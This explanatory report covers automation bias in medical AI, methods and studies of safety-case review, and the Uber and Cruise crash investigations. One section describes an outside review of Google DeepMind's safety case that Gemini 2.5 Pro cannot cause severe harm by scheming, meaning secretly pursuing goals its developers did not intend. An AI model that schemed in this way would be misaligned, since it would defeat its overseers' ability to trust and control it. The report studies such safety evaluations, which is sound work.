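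People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are paying attention. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. The participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. An accurate AI system's mistakes are rare targets too, so improving the system may make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

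Targets are usually far more common in experiments than at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, whereas real screening finds cancer in about five women in every 1,000. Detection rates from such experiments may therefore be higher than in everyday screening.

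Reviewers may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of two-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors. They often recognised that the AI's ratings were wrong but rarely revised their own.

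### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of automation bias in medicine. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

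| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the five very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, says they had more than 15 years of experience on average. Inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow suggestions that overstated how serious a finding was.

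If the rates in the table apply to all 40 images, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if they had accepted every suggestion. They did worse because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and also rejected some of the correct ones.

These figures do not measure the detection rate in ordinary screening. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, without using an AI system. Wrong suggestions made up 30 percent of the main set, which Sánchez calls far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The correct suggestions also helped the radiologists, so the fall from 80 to 20 percent is larger than a fall measured from their unaided performance would be. The study is still good evidence that advice can mislead specialists in their own field.

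In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

A pedestrian braking system's most dangerous failure is to do nothing, and a study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service tested a similar failure, in which AI did not mark a cancer. The readers read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. Eye tracking offered a likely explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them. With only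 ten readers and a set of images with unusually many AI errors, the study cannot give a precise rate, but its result casts doubt on the assumption that a system that flags nothing leaves a person's judgement unaffected.

### An AI system that gradually failed

In these experiments, the AI's error rate was fixed. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice a system getting worse. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. They listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations.

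The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 percent accurate in tests. They edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten recordings, they also paired the sound with a picture of a different recording as a further sign that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last, where every AI recommendation was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so 58 percent is also how often participants disagreed with the AI in the last block, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

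Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a task design that makes people think for themselves before relying on a machine. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that answering first would help people reject wrong recommendations, but in the last block the group that answered first was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the recommendation first.

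The result is better evidence against a large benefit from cognitive forcing than for harm. The gap between the groups varied significantly over the whole experiment, but with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the difference in the last block alone could be due to chance. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in an online experiment, compared with showing people explanations alone. Participants in that experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The two studies differed in their tasks, participants and types of AI error, so cognitive forcing may work in some settings and not in others.

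The answers that people gave before seeing a recommendation did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, even when the sounds and pictures no longer matched. People were therefore changing right answers to wrong ones after seeing the recommendation. Their confidence in their initial answers nevertheless fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people who had been told the system was 96 percent accurate doubted themselves when they disagreed with it.

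After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed this.

A system in a hospital would probably deteriorate more slowly and not reach zero accuracy, which could make the decline harder to notice. But a doctor would normally have more information than one recording and a few details about the patient. Schlicker and colleagues also cannot separate the effects of the wrong recommendations and the mismatched pictures in the last block, although the stable unaided answers suggest that the recommendations mattered more.

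Experience with a real system supports the same conclusion. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that independent researchers later found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one patient at a time, so they had little chance of working out the overall error rate.

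Clear signs of failure help people catch wrong outputs. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They readily identified faults that caused an automatic test to fail, but often missed faults that passed the available tests, while remaining very confident. This result is encouraging for failures that a machine can detect, but human review is most valuable for failures that a machine misses.

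### Explanations and wrong diagnoses

An explanation might help an overseer catch errors by giving them something to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats of output from the language model GPT-4 with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's output, including any mistakes.

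| What the radiologists saw | Model's own accuracy | Gain over working alone | How often they gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would explain. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation given with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct. Agreement with the model's errors was highest with the list of possible diagnoses, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon.

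Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives this little support, because radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Much of the gain may have come from cases where the model was right. The model also did slightly better when it reasoned step by step, although the advantage of showing the reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's output was correct. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

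The error figures are also rough, because the model was wrong about only four of the 20 patients with step-by-step reasoning, and the patients it got wrong varied between formats. The experiment is good evidence that an output's format affects accuracy, but weaker evidence about which format helps people catch errors.

### Better on average, but poor at catching errors

People often do better with AI than without it, and the strongest evidence comes from trials with patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, so the extra detections did not come with more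 missed cancers. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 55 percent of patients with AI and 40 percent without it. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 trials that also found that AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps.

These trials are larger and more realistic than the experiments on automation bias. They do not contradict them, because a person can gain a lot from a system's correct outputs while catching few of its errors. Accuracy with AI depends on both:

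accuracy with AI = r × A + (1 − r) × C

Here r is the share of AI outputs that are right, A is how often the person is right in those cases, and C is how often the person is right when the AI is wrong. Suppose someone is right 80 percent of the time alone, 96 percent of the time when the AI is right, and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong:

| AI outputs that are right | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy alone | Cases in which AI and person are both wrong |
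|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 80% | 3% |
| 80% | 85% | 80% | 12% |
| 60% | 74% | 80% | 24% |

In the first row, AI support is a great improvement. But if the AI's errors fall on cases of ordinary difficulty, the person would get 80 percent of those cases right alone and gets only 40 percent right with the AI. Using the 80 percent figure in a safety argument would give 1 percent as the share of all cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong, when the true share is 3 percent. With these numbers, the person does better alone once the AI's accuracy falls below about 71 percent. The same pattern appeared in the last three blocks of the heart-sound experiment, where participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it.

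A trial that reports only average accuracy cannot show whether the overseer reliably catches the AI's errors. Estimating the error-catching rate (C) requires cases in which the AI was wrong. A good system produces few of these, so even a large trial may contain too few for a precise estimate.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had conditions that are hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 75 percent of the time with the assistant and 62 percent without it.

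The assistant also ran in the background when doctors could not see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake independently. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave its diagnosis first in 56 percent of consultations if they could see it and in 39 percent if they could not. Many of these cases were hard, so automation bias does not explain every shared mistake. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, but it is large enough to take seriously. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The doctors who worked without it could not look anything up, which probably made its average benefit look larger than it would be in a real clinic.

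People can also fail to benefit from a system that is better than they are. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not measure why, but the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. Urging overseers to be more sceptical could make this worse, since they may then reject right outputs as well as wrong ones.

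The person's accuracy without AI may also change. After four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, the share of unassisted procedures in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 percent. The study compared two three-month periods, so different patients or seasonal effects could explain some of the fall. If doctors did lose skill or attention, a safety argument based on their earlier performance would overestimate how many of the AI's errors they can catch.

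## Studies of reviewers examining safety cases

If a developer assumes that the driver will catch nine in ten of a braking system's misses, it has to justify that figure in the safety case, and a reviewer has to decide whether to believe it. According to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues' *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the developer usually reviews its own case first, and a certification authority then accepts or rejects it. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, and the authority's reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do.

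### How a review proceeds

Reviewers start with the scope. They need to know which system the case covers, where people will use it, what counts as harm and what decision the case is meant to support. SMIRK's safety case, for example, would not help a carmaker that wanted to sell the system for city driving.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) describes the remaining steps. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram, with each claim supported by the claims and evidence below it. The reviewer works out what the argument is, then checks its form, for example whether any claim lacks support or depends on itself. Software can do some of these checks. If definitions or explanations of steps are missing, the reviewer can ask for them before continuing.

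Next, the reviewer judges each inference, meaning each step from supporting statements to a claim. Safety arguments rarely establish anything with certainty, so the reviewer has to decide whether the support is strong enough. The standard gives six things to consider, which might apply to a braking system like this:

| Criterion | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The developers claim to have dealt with all hazards but give no evidence about ghost braking |
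| Dependency | Two sets of test results come from the same flawed simulator |
| Definition | The claim holds only in conditions that drivers seldom meet |
| Directness | The developers show that they followed a good process, not that the detector works |
| Relevance | The tests used an earlier version of the detector |
| Robustness | The detector only just meets its target, even on optimistic assumptions |

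The reviewer also audits the evidence by checking that each document exists, that it supports the claim and that competent people produced it. If the developers say they have closed every entry in the hazard log, the reviewer should check the log.

The last step is to search for defeaters that the developers have not mentioned. Some are rebuttals, which are evidence that a claim is false, such as an incident report about a failure that supposedly never happened. Others undercut an inference without disputing the evidence. In the standard's example, a driver travelling at 80 mph is inferred to be breaking the speed limit, but this does not follow if the car is on a private road. The search is hard because it has no clear stopping point and because the reviewer must already know relevant facts, such as that the road is private.

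Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers who have to find the argument in hundreds of pages may comment mainly on the presentation.

### Two reviewers and three safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports a small test of how many fallacies, or pieces of faulty reasoning, individual reviewers find. Two of the researchers separately read three real safety cases and marked every fallacy they saw. They then compared notes and agreed on which marks were justified.

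One case concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, another the safety of European airspace as a whole, and the third a Swiss store for radioactive waste. Both airspace cases were preliminary.

| Safety case | Pages read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
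| Waste store | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(The reviewers later agreed that one of the three marks on the waste store case was a false alarm.)

In the separation case, the developers gave four reasons for believing that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of these reasons were only that they had specified some part of the training, which does not show that the training is good. In the whole-airspace case, the developers argued that each region was safe but did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Both reviewers noticed that omission.

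The overlap in the separation case allows a capture-recapture estimate like the one SMIRK's team made. Reviewer A found 4 of the 18 flaws that reviewer B found, or 22 percent. If A found 22 percent of all the flaws, then A's 15 imply a total of about 68:

15 × 18 / 4 ≈ 68

The two reviewers found 29 between them, so about 39 flaws, more than half, would remain unseen.

This estimate is fragile. All four shared flaws were of one kind, in which the reasons given do not support the claim. The developers had used the same faulty inference 15 times. Reviewer B marked all 15, while reviewer A marked the first four and then ignored the rest. The result depends heavily on how one counts these repeats:

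| Treatment of the repeated inference | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Shared | Estimated total | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the marks as they are | 15 | 18 | 4 | 68 | 29 |
| Assume A had marked every repeat | 26 | 18 | 15 | 31 | 29 |
| Count all 15 as one flaw | 12 | 4 | 1 | 48 | 15 |
| Leave it out | 11 | 3 | 0 | No estimate | 14 |

The two reviewers found no flaws in common except one inference that the developers repeated throughout the argument. Each marked two passages as ambiguous, but not the same two. This lack of overlap is more informative than any of the totals. The number of unseen flaws could be about 2 or about 39, and without the repeated inference the reviewers' findings don't overlap at all, so they can't be used to estimate it.

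Two people are too few to show how reviewers differ in general. Reviewer A knew more about logic and found a greater variety of fallacies, so training may explain part of the difference. Neither reviewer was an expert in the systems, and they examined only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe. The study is still good evidence that one careful reader can miss many flaws.

Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies, grouped by the type of argument in which they occur. A reviewer who comes across statistics, for example, can turn to the entries on small and unrepresentative samples. The researchers planned controlled trials of whether the list helps people detect fallacies.

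### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, the term AI researchers use for secretly pursuing goals a model's developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed it. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which came to roughly four person-months in total. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

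The reviewers had trouble establishing the scope of the safety case. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on releasing the model or had written it as research. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, with its about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory that people might connect to it.

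The main terms were also too imprecise. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The abstract's claim that the model was "almost certainly" incapable of severe harm appeared without that qualifier in the diagram of the argument.

The reviewers then found gaps in the evidence. One step in the argument was that people working under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The only support they found for it was a short paragraph of intuitive reasoning. As counter-examples, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

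The CrowdStrike incident contradicts the step as DeepMind worded it. But Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's reasoning was about sabotage. The counter-examples are therefore weaker against what DeepMind probably meant.

The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's test results moderately supported a narrow claim about how the model performs on those tests, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use.

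Several of these criticisms depend on the purpose of the safety case. The reviewers applied standards appropriate for deciding whether to deploy a system, and a research paper would not normally contain a full hazard analysis. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do, and considered the gaps typical of the field.

The six reviewers report that they began by reading the safety case separately and writing down their doubts. These first notes contained many of the concerns that the team later developed, and the members with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more. When the team returned to the notes at the end, it found a few significant points that six weeks of structured work had not followed up. One was that DeepMind had treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.

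Searching for counter-examples and writing three full arguments against the case also produced new objections. Two members tried rating how strongly each piece of evidence supported each claim. They found that this made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the ratings were not directly useful. With closer contact, the team could have returned the case early and asked for the missing information instead of spending time reconstructing it.

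The review shows that outsiders can find substantial problems in a published safety case with modest resources. It does not show that their method, Assurance 2.0, finds more than careful reading would, since no second team reviewed the case without it. Bloomfield helped develop the method. The team had already found many of the problems in its first, unstructured reading, although it had studied the method the week before.

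### Confirmation bias and the replies

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) places it first among the problems Leveson, who developed STPA, sees in safety cases. A team asked to argue that its system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. According to a summary of Leveson's view on a mailing list for safety specialists, the regulator may then adopt the same mindset instead of challenging it.

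Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, was not persuaded. In his reply in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), he asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the same bias, since they also assess evidence that a manufacturer has prepared. A message in a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), objected that a poor safety argument does not prove that a system is dangerous, because some systems with such arguments turn out to be safe. Another message in the same discussion added that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation. Its author saw no systematic bias in the assessors.

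These replies draw on professional experience, not measurement, and a bias that assessors share would be hard for them to notice. They do expose a gap in the criticism, though, because showing that safety cases make the problem worse would require comparing them with another form of approval. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias, but Hobbs's own experiment tested only whether the notation affects the structure of the argument.

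The criticism is plausible even without such a comparison. In the capture-the-flag experiment, many people seem to have approved faulty rules because they stopped looking once they had found one plan that worked. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York, a centre of safety-case research, also take the risk seriously in *Safety Cases*. They reject some other objections, such as the claim that developers always write safety cases at the end of a project.

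As a remedy, Leveson suggests that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues took this approach, which probably helps explain why they looked for counter-examples.

### Lists and records of defeaters

A reviewer searching for defeaters still needs to know where to look. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) collected defeaters from six published safety arguments and sorted them into seven categories. Most of their examples concern small drones.

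| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The developers infer enough power for an eight-minute flight from two one-minute flights |
| Context | Someone has configured the battery monitor wrongly |
| Validity of evidence | The tests of the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | The stated radio range does not specify whether it allows for trees and buildings |
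| Structure | The transmitter has no backup |
| Adversary | Someone jams the radio signal |
| Uncertainty | Something nobody anticipated confuses the obstacle detector |

The list could remind a reviewer to consider sabotage or outdated requirements, but its last category is only a label for unforeseen hazards. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories might discourage people from thinking of new defeaters, and they have not yet tested the taxonomy with users. Many of the examples are ordinary hazards that a good hazard analysis should already have found.

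Once someone has raised a defeater, later reviewers need to know what happened to it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a one-page form that records what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded. They derived 16 criteria for such records from 46 papers and tried the form on a drone and on a molecular device that could deliver drugs. They found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work" and were too vague to be useful.

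The drone card shows how the form can help a reviewer see a gap by putting the problem and the proposed remedy on the same page. The developers had assumed that combining several sensors would make obstacle detection more reliable. The card records that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors, and lists glare and radar clutter among the conditions that cause trouble. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing towards the sun, which would do nothing about radar clutter.

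A team can complete a card without searching thoroughly for flaws. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts to appear rigorous but leaves out the serious ones. They have not tested whether reviewers find more flaws with the cards than without them.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into rules and had four language models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, use them to review safety cases and similar arguments from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models identified some real problems, but they also invented some and made comments too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to refine the reviews. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but these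 scores don't show what share of the problems the models found. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do considerably better.

It is hard to measure the improvement when experts disagree about what a good objection is. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed ratings of 171 defeaters that a language model had written for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the machine that protects CERN's particle collider. Two safety experts rated how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered, using a scale from 0 to 2. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

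κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the cruise control, the experts gave the same rating for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 percent. Chance would produce about 57 percent, because both experts gave most of the defeaters the top rating, so kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa, for "where" in the same case, was 0.44. The experts evidently disagreed about which objections were weak, much as Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed about which passages were ambiguous.

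Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to predict the ratings, using the defeaters on which the experts had agreed. It scored 0.84 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Such a program can apply the experts' shared standard consistently, but it cannot determine which expert was right when they disagreed.

### Confidence scores

Other researchers have proposed having reviewers rate the parts of an argument and using a formula to calculate how much confidence the argument deserves. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such proposals. Most proposers had offered only a worked example as evidence. Graydon and Holloway found that each of nine techniques gave implausible results in some cases, and they knew of little evidence that any of the 12 would be trustworthy in practice.

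An example in one proposal calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. Suppose the two have equal weight, the proof is certainly valid and the specification is certainly wrong. The formula gives a confidence of 50 percent, although a valid proof of the wrong specification is no reason to trust the result.

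### Whether reviewed systems are safer

Even a reviewer who finds every flaw in an argument improves safety only if somebody then changes the system or how people use it. Habli and colleagues looked for evidence that safety cases make systems safer and concluded that it is weak. The main study of the question relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports from large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Practitioners often speak well of safety cases, but this might be because writing one makes it seem worthwhile.

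A proper test would be expensive. For aircraft software, Habli and colleagues suggest comparing a full safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents the aviation standard already requires. Researchers would first examine whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count safety incidents involving the software over five years of use. Companies are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice, and serious accidents are too rare for a small study to detect a difference. The comparison also would not separate the effect of reviewing the case from that of writing it.

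Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases are useless, since most other safety activities lack such evidence too. They consider case studies inside real companies the most practical next step.

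## Accident investigations: requirements and checks that failed

Accident investigators often see more of a company's inner workings than researchers do. They can obtain recordings, internal messages and training records, and trace the harm back to the requirement or check that failed.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental self-driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing.

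The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents independently and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down |
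| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "unknown object" and "vehicle" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held back braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently | Began to steer at 0.02 seconds |
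| 0 | Hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected the woman in time but did not predict where she was going. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to move along it. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

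Other people at Uber knew about such pedestrians. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Interview studies of ordinary projects also found requirements that some people knew about but nobody had written down.

A requirement to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere would not have been enough, because the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The system also needed a requirement to keep an object's history when its classification changes, which would have helped even when the classification was wrong. Uber made both changes after the crash. In its simulation of the same events, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact.

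The requirements for emergency braking were also inadequate. Uber had programmed the one-second wait because it worried about false alarms, much as SMIRK's developers worried about ghost braking. After the wait, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely, and no requirement told it to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

The car was about 22 metres away when the wait began. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once. But a separate limit on how quickly braking could increase would have prevented most of this reduction. Uber later removed the wait, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and quadrupled the second limit.

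The design relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. It called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. This fits the laboratory evidence on inattentive overseers, although starting a television show is more deliberate than a lapse of attention.

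Uber had also given up other protections. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

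The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

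### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The woman had entered a crossing against the signal, walked across the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and knocked her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

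Cruise (2024) released two investigations that it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman walks into the crossing and across the taxi's lane. The taxi speeds up because the system predicts that she will be out of the way |
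| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands about 6.5 metres in front of the taxi, which could still avoid her by braking at once |
| −0.25 | The system orders the brakes to engage |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the system records a side collision |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the taxi |
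| 8.8 | The taxi comes to its final stop |

Experts disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it, but Koopman objects that the taxi accelerated towards a person in a crossing and did not react when another car hit her a few feet away. They agree about the second movement, since Exponent also thinks an alert human driver would have stopped to investigate.

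The taxi moved again because its response depended on where it had been hit. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision led it to pull over into the outermost lane. The object-locating sensors detected only one of the woman's legs, and the system wrongly placed her beside the taxi. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly. Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. In Jackson's terms, the taxi followed its specification (S), but E included the false assumption that the system would correctly locate the person after a collision.

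### Which requirement would have kept the taxi still

Koopman proposes that the car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous. The aim is right, but the software had calculated a position for the woman, and that position was wrong. The requirement works only if the system can detect when its estimate of someone's position is unreliable.

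Koopman also suggests waiting briefly for remote staff after a collision. A stricter version can be written in temporal logic:

G ((h ∧ ¬a ∧ Y s) → s)

Here h means "the car has hit something that may be a person", a means "a human has looked and allowed it to move", and s means "the car is stationary". As before, Y refers to the previous moment. The formula means that once the car has stopped after such a collision, it stays stopped until a human allows it to move.

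This rule would have kept the taxi still after 1.78 seconds, and nobody would have had to foresee the Nissan's involvement to write it. The rule uses only information that the system had correct. The system had detected a collision, and its collision software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person.

However, a stationary taxi can block traffic or a fire engine. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for this, and Koopman suggests that the criticism may have influenced the design. Emergency service managers and pedestrian injury researchers might reasonably want different rules, so a team would need to consult both.

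Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company said that a taxi with the new version would have remained stationary.

The remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because the taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped and was not required to wait for them. One of them reported being able to "see and hear the bumps". Koopman argues that a safety driver in the taxi could have intervened, and that Cruise probably removed its safety drivers too early.

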